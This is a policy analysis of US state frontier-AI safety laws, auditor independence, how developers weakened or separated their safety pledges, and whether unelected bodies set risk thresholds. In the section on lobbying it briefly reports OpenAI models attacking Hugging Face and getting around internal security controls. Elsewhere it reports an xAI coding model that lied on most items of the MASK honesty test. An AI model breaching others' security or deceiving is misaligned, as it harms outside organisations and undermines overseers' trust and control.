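Those experts are scarce, and many have worked for more than one side. By the time Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53 in November 2026, five of its thirteen contributors had changed jobs. Their new employers included Anthropic, OpenAI and a California state agency, and two had joined the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving.

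The career of Ball, the adviser who went to OpenAI, shows how few people are shaping the rules for private verifiers. When he published his proposal for private governance, he was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. Fathom also sponsored SB 813, according to the California Senate's floor analysis. So one small organisation supported both the academic case for licensed verifiers and the Californian bill. There is nothing improper about this, since think tanks exist to turn ideas into laws, and legislators removed the liability protection closest to Ball's scheme.

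Most of these moves have innocent explanations, and an auditor who has worked at a developer knows where to look for problems. But an auditor who hopes for a much better-paid job at a developer has a reason not to annoy it. AB 1405 stops her from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way. An earlier version would also have barred her from working for the developer for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped that rule but kept the restriction on people moving from developer to auditor.

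When staff move between auditors and their overseers, they can also seriously undermine oversight. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to settle SEC charges that included using confidential lists of the audits that the oversight board planned to inspect. Former board employees whom KPMG had hired helped it get the lists.

Long bans on changing jobs would reduce some of these risks, but they might also deter talented people from becoming auditors. Frontier developers pay far more than a small audit firm or a state agency can. Having a public body assign auditors to developers would help more, since an auditor could then upset one company without losing her next contract, but she could still hope for a job at a developer. To address that, states would probably need to make public auditing a career that people want to stay in, with competitive pay and enough interesting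 work.

### The five questions

| Question | Illinois audits | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Hadfield and Clark's design | Ball's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | The developer; the auditor, where the framework is vague | The state sets criteria for verifiers, who propose their own methods | The government sets outcomes; private regulators write the details | Private bodies |
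| Who can demand an explanation? | The auditor | A verifier or auditor, if a developer hires one | The private regulator | The private body, if a developer opts in |
| Who judges? | The auditor, then a court if the attorney general sues | The verifier or auditor; a court can consider the audit in a lawsuit over harm | The private regulator, under government supervision | The private body, under government supervision |
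| Who can punish? | A court, for breaking the law | The state can remove a verifier or auditor | The private regulator can penalise companies; the government can revoke its licence | The private body can withdraw a certificate; the government can revoke its licence |
| Who can change the rule? | The developer, for its framework; the legislature, for the law | The state agency, for its criteria; verifiers, for their methods; the legislature, for the law | The government, for outcomes; private regulators, for details | Private bodies, for their standards; the legislature, for the scheme |

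Of the four arrangements, only Hadfield and Clark's requires the government to decide what level of safety it wants before private bodies start work. Illinois has given its auditors much less formal power than Hadfield and Clark would give private regulators. But its legislators never decided what counts as an "adequate safeguard", so an auditor who has to interpret that phrase in a framework will have no public guidance.

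## How companies adjust their promises and their lobbying

Illinois auditors, like California's attorney general, will hold a developer to whatever it wrote in its framework. A developer that expects this can either promise less or take more care to keep its promises.

### When a vague promise pays

Suppose a developer is choosing between two sentences for its framework. The strict one promises that outside testers will confirm the developer's safeguards before it releases any dangerous model, while the vague one promises "appropriate" safeguards. The figures in this example are invented.

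The strict promise earns the developer $5 million in goodwill from customers who care about safety, and the vague one earns $4 million. The developer estimates a 20% chance of breaking the strict promise, because a deadline may tempt it to release a model before the testers finish. It estimates only a 2% chance of breaking the vague promise in a way that anyone could prove. The attorney general has a 50% chance of catching either breach. The expected penalty is the chance of a breach times the chance of detection times the fine.

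| | Strict promise | Vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | $5 million | $4 million |
| Net gain with a $1 million fine | $4.9 million | $3.99 million |
| Net gain with a $20 million fine | $3 million | $3.8 million |
| Net gain with a $20 million fine and a legal minimum | $3 million | $2 million |

The vague promise is better for the developer when it saves more in expected penalties than it loses in goodwill. On these figures, that happens once the fine passes about $11 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is too low to make this developer either vague or careful. A much higher fine would push the developer towards the vague promise unless legislators also changed something else.

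Better detection has the same effect. If an auditor caught every breach, a company would do better with the vague promise at fines above about $5.6 million. In California the chance of detection may be well under 50%. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

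A legal minimum changes the result. Suppose legislators required outside testing before release, whatever a company's framework said. A developer that skipped the test would then break the law whether its framework used the strict sentence or the vague one, so the vague one would no longer help it avoid a fine. The developer would choose the strict sentence at any level of fine, and a higher fine would only give it more reason to finish its tests. For promises that go beyond the minimum, the developer would still face the original choice between strict and vague wording.

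The developer could also put the strict promise in a voluntary policy and the vague one in the document that the law makes binding. If customers don't notice the difference, it keeps all $5 million of goodwill and risks only the penalty for the vague promise. Even with a $20 million fine, it would gain $4.8 million, more than either promise earns alone. SB 53's duty to comply would not cover the voluntary policy, though deception law might.

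### A model that punishes only those who pledge

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) found that punishing only the companies that take risks after promising to be safe can work better than punishing every company that takes risks.

In their game-theory model, two developers race for a large prize. In each round a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs money, and unsafe work is *s* times as fast. A developer that works unsafely has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns the most. When the race is short, there are three possible situations:

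- If *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, the developers do best as a group by taking risks, and they take them.
- If *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), they would do better as a group by being safe, but each is tempted to cut corners.
- If *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), they do best by being safe, and they are.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the middle range runs from a 33% to a 78% chance of disaster. Developers need outside pressure only in this range. Punishing all unsafe work helps there, but it can also suppress risk-taking in the low range, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model.

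Han and colleagues therefore let the two developers pledge to each other to work safely. If one breaks the pledge, the other developer or an outside institution slows the violator down. A developer that refuses to pledge can take risks without punishment. With pledges available, developers openly took risks when the danger was low, and they worked safely more often in the middle range of danger. When punishment was inefficient, some developers pledged and then cheated.

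The pledges work because they are mutual. In the model, a developer that is willing to pledge will work safely only if its rival pledges too, so the rival gains no head start by refusing. SB 53 lacks this feature because a framework binds the company that wrote it whatever its rivals have promised. A company that promises little can therefore gain an advantage over one that promises a lot.

The model is less useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because it counts only what the developers gain and lose. It leaves out the people killed by an engineered pathogen, so a 30% chance of disaster can appear worth taking. It also assumes the punisher sees every breach.

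### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

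Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk. The second promise resembles the mutual pledges in Han and colleagues' model. But Anthropic decides whether either condition is met, and it expects that it will often lack the information to be sure. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). This does not commit it to pausing.

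In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a "roadmap" of safety goals. Anthropic (2026) said these "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals drew on the approach it had been advocating for legislation. So the company's policy has moved closer to the kind of law it supported, with more reporting and fewer rules about when to stop.

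Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could not by itself implement the highest safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers. It also argued in the policy that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

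Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, gave a somewhat different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, stressing that the views were his own. He wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and had not prompted the revision. He was mainly concerned that the pledge distorted the company's assessment of risk. Staff knew that declaring a model too dangerous would force a damaging pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think anyone had made an unreasonable decision as a result.

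This is a serious argument against strict promises, and it would be stronger if breaking one also led to a fine. Karnofsky also doubted that any frontier company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, the public lost a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. Even so, people could have used the old pledge to shame the company for breaking it.

Two months before it dropped its pause pledge, Anthropic wrote in a post about its plans for complying with SB 53 that the law would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". SB 53 lets a developer drop a promise if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons for dropping the pledge the same day, so the law would have required little more of it even if the pledge had been legally binding.

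### Separate documents for the law

The pledge was probably never in the binding document. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, before any other major developer had set out how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

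Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls Anthropic's compliance framework much thinner than its voluntary policy. She says the framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, so she is a committed critic. Anthropic says the document explains its approach to safeguards. Both descriptions could be accurate, because SB 53 requires little detail. New York's stricter wording may force Anthropic to be more specific from January 2027.

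OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The document is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of laws including SB 53, and it also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would continue to cover practices that go beyond the law. In another dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could now argue that SB 53 does not enforce the wording of the Preparedness Framework.

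The new document contains real commitments. It repeats the Preparedness Framework's threshold for helping novices make biological or chemical weapons almost word for word. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model until it has reduced any unacceptable remaining risk. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment". The document has nothing as explicit as the Preparedness Framework's rule that OpenAI must stop developing a model at the Critical level. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the text, an example of the legal framing that Blichner and Molander describe.

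Law seems to have made OpenAI promise more on one subject, manipulation. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework no longer treated manipulation as a critical risk. The EU code, which works here like the legal minimum in the example, requires signatories to address harmful manipulation, and OpenAI includes it in the new document. However, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and sets no threshold for the risk.

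### Law or competition?

Competition explains the weaker promises better than law does. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's rewrite in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

xAI's conduct also suggests that promises were fragile before SB 53. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because the promise contained a number, anyone could see the problem at once, which is exactly why a cautious lawyer might advise a company to leave numbers out.

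Despite the timing, law could still have influenced companies' promises. The EU's code was already in draft by early 2025, and companies could see that state laws might follow. A company that weakened a promise for fear of lawsuits would also have little reason to say so.

The law better explains the separate documents, since both companies said they wrote them to meet legal requirements. A developer that wants credit for strict promises without the legal risk would also separate them, as in the example. The separation may also have an innocent explanation, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in its own way and Anthropic said it wanted to keep its voluntary policy focused on its main safety measures instead of covering every legal duty. Whatever the motive, the companies now keep some of their strictest promises outside the documents that the attorney general can most easily enforce.

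### When courts adopt the companies' routines

Companies can also influence what a law means after it has passed. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, because part of the law's content comes from inside the organisations it regulates. Her main evidence came from employment law.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating but did not specify how they could show they had complied. Employers responded by adopting equal-opportunity policies and internal grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended as protection against lawsuits. Once most large companies had these measures, judges began to treat them as a sign that an employer was fair.

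*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examines more than a thousand federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It distinguishes between mentioning an employer's procedure, treating it as relevant to the case, and deferring to it, where a judge accepted its existence as evidence of compliance without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period, especially when the workers who sued had little power. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave such procedures a formal role. Employers could defend themselves against some claims of harassment by supervisors by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent it and that the worker had unreasonably failed to use the complaints procedure.

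Court opinions leave out the many cases that settle, and some of the procedures that judges trusted may have worked well. But the study suggests how Teubner's over-socialisation could happen without anyone intending it.

The clearest sign of legal endogeneity in AI law would be a judge rejecting a claim under SB 53 because the developer had a safety committee, a published framework and a system card, without asking whether its safeguards worked. Auditors in Illinois could make a similar judgment before any court does, by finding that a developer "substantially complied" because its paperwork was complete, and courts could then rely on their reports. A ruling against a developer that had all the usual routines would be evidence against legal endogeneity.

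It is hard to say which is more likely. Judges cannot easily tell whether a safeguard against a rare catastrophe works, so they have reason to judge a company's routines instead. But a suit under SB 53 would come from a state attorney general, who is much harder to ignore than a single worker.

California's legislators have already taken the step that Edelman observed in judges, by calling published frameworks an industry best practice and then requiring them by law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

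### What companies asked legislators for

OpenAI, Google and Meta argued against SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI said the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, the same month legislators cut the bill's maximum fine and narrowed its definition of an incident. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed several civil society groups and unions among the bill's supporters and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among its opponents. Anthropic said SB 53 formalised practices that responsible developers already followed. The law therefore required little change from Anthropic, while less careful rivals would have to catch up.

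OpenAI went further on 2 June 2026, when it published a blueprint for a federal law based on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Pritzker had not yet signed. OpenAI was now supporting a bill with yearly independent audits, a requirement that California's legislators had rejected. But the blueprint also included *preemption*, under which federal law overrides state law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says that OpenAI set out preemption in far more detail than the thresholds, the tests or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress adopted preemption first, states could lose their powers before a federal system was ready to take over.

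Eight days later, Anthropic published a proposal for government testing modelled on aviation safety, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes. Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed a regime at least as strict as the strongest measures it was proposing. The two companies therefore disagree about whether state legislators and attorneys general should keep their power over developers in the meantime, which matters a great deal for democratic control.

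In August 2026, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models getting around internal security controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls this a reversal because OpenAI had opposed "the bill" in 2024, but that must refer to SB 1047, since SB 53 did not exist yet.

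### Influence or sincere support?

A company's support for a bill is better evidence of sincerity when the bill would burden the company. OpenAI's August proposal partly meets this standard, because it would create a duty that covers the company's recent failure. But the proposal came when legislators were likely to act anyway and OpenAI had already begun to improve its safeguards. Neither of the changes that Engadget reports would raise SB 53's fines or let officials demand a developer's documents. Support for SB 813 and AB 1405, California's later laws on auditors, would be even weaker evidence, since neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

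Anthropic has asked for more outside oversight than its rivals have. Its Responsible Scaling Policy says third parties should probably decide whether a developer's argument that its models are safe is good enough. Anthropic now decides this for itself. It would lose real power under such a rule, but it gives up nothing until a legislature agrees.

A company can support a bill both sincerely and out of self-interest, and voters can rarely tell the two motives apart. It matters more whether legislators can get advice from anyone besides the companies. In California they could, because three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, but the late amendments still mostly favoured developers.

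Companies also influence legislation through their voluntary practices. Karnofsky observes that legislators find it much easier to require something developers already do than something nobody has tried. He hopes companies will adopt more safety measures that do not slow them down, so that laws can gradually make those measures compulsory. By the same reasoning, a measure becomes harder to require when companies abandon it. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, legislators who wanted to require pauses lost their best example of a company that had committed to one.

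## The argument that power passes to unelected bodies

Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the EU all left someone else to decide how safe a frontier model has to be. Unver warns that expert-led governance of this kind can move political questions, including what level of risk is acceptable, out of democratic debate and into technical bodies. A full version of the argument needs four premises:

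1. Statutes leave the decisive content of safety rules open.
2. The people who fill it in are unelected, and elected politicians control them only weakly.
3. That content includes choices about values, such as how much risk of mass death to accept.
4. Legal force puts these choices further from democratic control than they were before.

If all four claims are true, turning safety frameworks into law has taken some power away from the public. The claim about legal force is the easiest to dispute, because companies used to make these choices alone. The rest of the argument is mostly right, though it sometimes applies to different bodies from the ones its supporters have in mind.

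### How much the laws leave open

Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, above which a developer must hold a model back. Whether a developer releases a dangerous model could depend on that threshold.

Obernolte and Trahan's federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), comes closer to supplying one. A model's safeguards would be acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. For the largest developers, licensed private verifiers would apply this test.

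Suppose a model will probably bring $100 billion in benefits but might help someone kill a million people. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations. At that value, the disaster would cost $13 trillion, so the model would pass if the chance of disaster were below about 1 in 130. Many people would find that monstrous. The bill does not require this calculation, and a verifier could give catastrophes extra weight, but then a private organisation would be choosing the weight.

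The best objection is that legislators left these questions open on purpose. An elected governor vetoed SB 1047, and legislators took the audits out of SB 53, so voters who dislike the result know which politicians to blame. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the delegation was illegitimate, but it doesn't show that legislators settled the content, since voting to delegate a decision still leaves it to someone else.

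### Majone's defence of unelected experts

The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone gave the best-known defence of unelected regulators in *Regulating Europe* (1996) and other works. He argued that politicians are tempted to abandon a long-term policy when it starts to lose them votes, because they have to win the next election. An independent body does not face that pressure and can keep to the policy, which is one reason many countries let a central bank set interest rates.

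The argument applies easily to frontier AI. A minister may sincerely promise never to allow models above a certain level of risk. But if a developer threatens to cancel a huge data centre a month before an election, the minister will want to make an exception, while a regulator with a secure job could refuse.

Majone thought experts could handle policies that can make nearly everyone better off, but he left policies that benefit some people at the expense of others to elected politicians. He also wanted tight constraints on the experts. A statute should give the agency a narrow goal, and the agency should explain its decisions, let the public take part and answer to the courts. Enough of these constraints can keep the agency under control without any single politician controlling it.

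Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied in *Why There Is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006) that most regulation has losers, who should be able to vote against it. They also argued that people often find out what they want by watching rival politicians argue. When an expert body settles a question quietly, no opposition party works out an alternative, and voters never form a view. Hardly anyone has an opinion about biological capability thresholds, perhaps because the subject is dull or because no candidate has ever had to defend one.

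Majone's own distinction supports his critics on catastrophic risk. Developers and their customers get much of the benefit of a powerful model, but the danger also falls on people who never use it. Choosing the acceptable level of risk therefore benefits some people at the expense of others, so by Majone's test politicians should make that choice. Experts could then judge whether a particular model stays within the limit.

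Some unelected bodies also meet Majone's conditions much better than others. New York's office works under a statute, issues formal regulations and reports to legislative leaders every year. The Under Secretary of Commerce whom the FRONTIER Act would put in charge of frontier AI would have to invite public comment on draft rules, and courts could review them. Industry members outnumber everyone else on JTC 21, but the European Commission checks its standards before they gain legal effect. An Illinois auditor has no public standard to apply and is paid by the company she audits, and a developer that sets its own threshold meets none of the conditions.

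So elected politicians do have only weak control, and they have the least control over private companies. Critics who worry mainly about agencies and committees are focusing on bodies whose role is easier to defend and which, in the United States, have much less say over the thresholds than companies do.

### Where expertise runs out

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid judgments about values. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. She should want far more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. This is the classic reply to the claim that safety thresholds are technical and voters have nothing useful to add.

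A capability test raises the same problem. Suppose a developer adds safeguards when a model scores above 60% on questions about making pathogens. Raising the cutoff to 80% would spare some harmless models from costly restrictions but leave some dangerous ones without the added safeguards. Better biological knowledge can reduce both kinds of mistake, but someone still has to judge how many product delays are justified to prevent one weapon.

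The physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), described questions that look scientific but that science cannot answer. One example was the probability of a very rare reactor accident, because engineers could not build thousands of reactors and wait to see how many failed. Frontier AI developers face a harder problem because they do not fully understand how their models work.

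The strongest objection is that value judgments, though present, are a small part of the problem. Much of a framework deals with ordinary engineering questions, such as how to store model weights or how quickly to block a stolen account. Disagreement about facts can also be far larger than disagreement about values. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, it makes little difference whether the public would accept 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 10,000.

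This is a good reason to spend money on better tests. But someone still has to decide what happens while the experts disagree. The developer could go ahead until somebody proves the model dangerous, or wait until it can prove the model safe. Expertise in pathogens does not qualify anyone to make that choice for everyone else. The premise about values therefore holds for thresholds, halting rules and the burden of proof, but not for most of the rest of a framework.

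### The same limit in four hands

A rule could bar developers from releasing a model if the yearly chance of its contributing to an incident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000. Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed this figure in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) as the point at which the risk of an industrial accident that deadly becomes intolerable. The agency based it on the risk that British society had tolerated from the oil and chemical sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary.

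Four hypothetical countries have this same limit. A company wrote it in the first, a standards committee in the second, an agency in the third and the legislature in the fourth. Courts in all four can fine a developer that exceeds it.

| Question | Company | Standards committee | Agency | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | Managers, with no duty to consult | Members, mostly from industry, by consensus | Appointed officials, after public comment | Elected representatives, in a recorded vote |
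| Who can demand an explanation? | The board and investors | The bodies that take part in the committee | Legislators and courts | Voters |
| Who judges? | The company's testers, then a court | An assessor using the committee's method, then a court | The agency's staff, then a court | Whoever the statute names, then a court |
| Who can punish? | A court | A court | A court | A court |
| Who can change the rule? | Managers, overnight | Members, usually over several years | Officials, after another round of comments | Legislators, by amending the law |

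If everyone estimates risk in the same way, people in all four countries are equally safe, but they have different ways to try to change the limit. Suppose a model nearly causes a disaster, and most people now want a limit of 1 in 50,000. If the legislature set the current limit, they can make it an election issue. If the agency set it, they can comment, sue or lobby the legislators who oversee the agency. If the committee set it, they can ask their national standards body to raise the matter. If the company set it, they can write to the company or campaign for a new law.

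A legislature's limit on catastrophic risk does little unless the legislature also controls how that risk is estimated. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 5,000 would take about 15,000 years of operation without one, if the model's record were the only evidence. Developers have to use theory and judgement instead, and an optimistic developer can satisfy any limit on paper. Legislators who set the limit but leave the estimating to developers may have less control than an agency that does both.

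What looks like a minor drafting detail can greatly change how much risk a rule allows. Suppose five developers each run ten models. If the limit applies to each model, the combined yearly chance of a catastrophe could reach about 1%. If it applies to each developer, the maximum is about 0.1%, a tenth as much.

At least one parliament has put a number like this into law. Since 2017, the Dutch Water Act has contained flood-protection standards based on the goal that nobody living behind the main dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. Politicians chose the level of protection, and engineers work out how strong each dike must be. The engineers have long records of rivers and storms. Frontier AI lacks such records, so an AI regulator would have to argue over the estimates far more often. Dividing the work this way would still be a big improvement on letting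 each developer choose both the limit and the method.

### Whether the public had this power before

No elected official set OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds before 2025. SB 53 and the AI Act each gave public officials some new power over developers. Compared with the voluntary frameworks, both laws therefore moved power towards the public, contrary to the premise that legal force puts the choices further from democratic control.

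A more careful critic would compare the laws with what legislators could have done instead. A weak law may make a stronger one harder to pass, because companies can say the state has already dealt with the problem. It may also make a company's own choices look like the state's. After SB 53, a developer can describe a very high threshold as part of the framework that California requires, and few people will know that no official approved it.

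Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe a similar effect when companies consult the public themselves. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and Meta has tried citizens' assemblies. These exercises may produce good ideas, but the company decides what to ask, whom to invite and whether to follow the advice, and it can leave out any question that threatens its business. Cohen and Suzor report that many critics see such participation as a way for the powerful to claim they have listened to everyone. A statute would give a company's choices more authority than any citizens' assembly it could organise would.

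There is little evidence yet that weak laws are blocking stronger ones. Illinois added audits within ten months of SB 53, and California legislated again the following year. The public has not concluded that politicians have done enough, either. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in a November NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

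The danger is much greater when one legislature can stop others from passing stricter rules. SB 53 stopped California's cities from doing so, and Congress could stop every state.

### Which electorate counts

California, New York and Illinois contain about a fifth of the American population. Their laws also affect everyone else, because developers rarely train a separate model for each state, and a framework that covers a model applies wherever people use it. EU law can spread in the same way, because companies that want to sell in Europe often find it cheapest to follow European rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the *Brussels effect*.

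In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that giving a say to everyone a decision might affect would mean giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. That seems much less absurd for frontier AI than for parking rules, since a pathogen that a model helped to design would spread beyond California.

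A narrower principle gives a say to the people whom a law binds. Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so on this view Californians may regulate them, even if Texans feel the effects. Texans have less to complain about than it seems. A Californian rule may delay a product they want, but without it they would live with a risk that a Californian company chose for them, also without their vote.

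American courts have faced the same question under the Constitution. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against algorithmic discrimination. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI argued that the state was regulating conduct elsewhere because the law covered any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident. This argument has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on xAI's claim.

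### Federal preemption at the end of 2026

Americans in every state help elect the federal government, which gives it one democratic advantage over California. But Congress has not overridden the states' AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

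President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) sets out the main steps. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

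None of this cancels a state law. The DOJ's AI Litigation Task Force has to persuade a court that the law breaks the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this with the airline industry, where Congress itself barred states from regulating prices and routes.

Political pressure may have done more than litigation to limit state AI regulation. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit in April, and in May Colorado replaced the disputed law with a weaker one. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the White House told the state's Senate leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.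 Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one.

Preemption by Congress would have a far better democratic claim, and the FRONTIER Act is the leading attempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft, from June 2026, would have overridden state laws for three years. The bill Obernolte introduced in July is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

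In exchange, Americans nationwide would get some protections that California lacks. A federal official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and developers would have to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt. The bill would leave general state laws in place, so California could probably still bring cases like its suit against OpenAI.

The bill's federal duties apply only to companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and the official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it. But the bill's ban on state rules applies to developers of any size. If better methods made smaller models dangerous, neither the states nor the new federal official could require the developers of those models to publish frameworks or report incidents unless Congress passed another law.

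The politics changed when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan's office published a plan for *floor preemption*, under which federal law would override only weaker state laws and states could keep or pass stricter ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. The current bill will expire with the old Congress in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

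As of early December 2026, no federal statute specifically overrides the three states' framework laws. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a Washington panel that month that companies need a consistent national approach and that conflicting rules hurt small firms most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia, on the same panel, called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

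Fifty incompatible rulebooks would be wasteful, as Schruers says, but the three framework laws are nearly identical and cover only the richest developers. A federal floor would give every American some protection through a legislature they helped elect, and would let states correct a weak national law. The main difficulty is telling which laws are stricter. A state might demand faster incident reports but no audits, and a judge would have to decide whether that protects people more or less than the federal rule.

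### Ways to tighten control

Even if unelected bodies have to fill in some of the rules, elected politicians and the public can still gain more control over them. The table shows which of the five questions each remedy mainly helps with, and its drawbacks.

| Remedy | Question it mainly improves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment on draft rules | Who writes the rule? | Months of delay |
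| Free access to standards | Who can demand an explanation? | Lost sales for standards bodies |
| Funded public-interest seats | Who writes the rule? | Public money or a levy on developers |
| Expiry dates | Who can change the rule? | A useful rule may lapse |
| Legislative veto | Who can change the rule? | Lobbyists get a second chance to kill a rule |
| Power to reject a weak framework | Who judges? | Salaries for expert staff |
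| Rights for outsiders to challenge | Who can demand an explanation? | Time spent on weak or tactical complaints |

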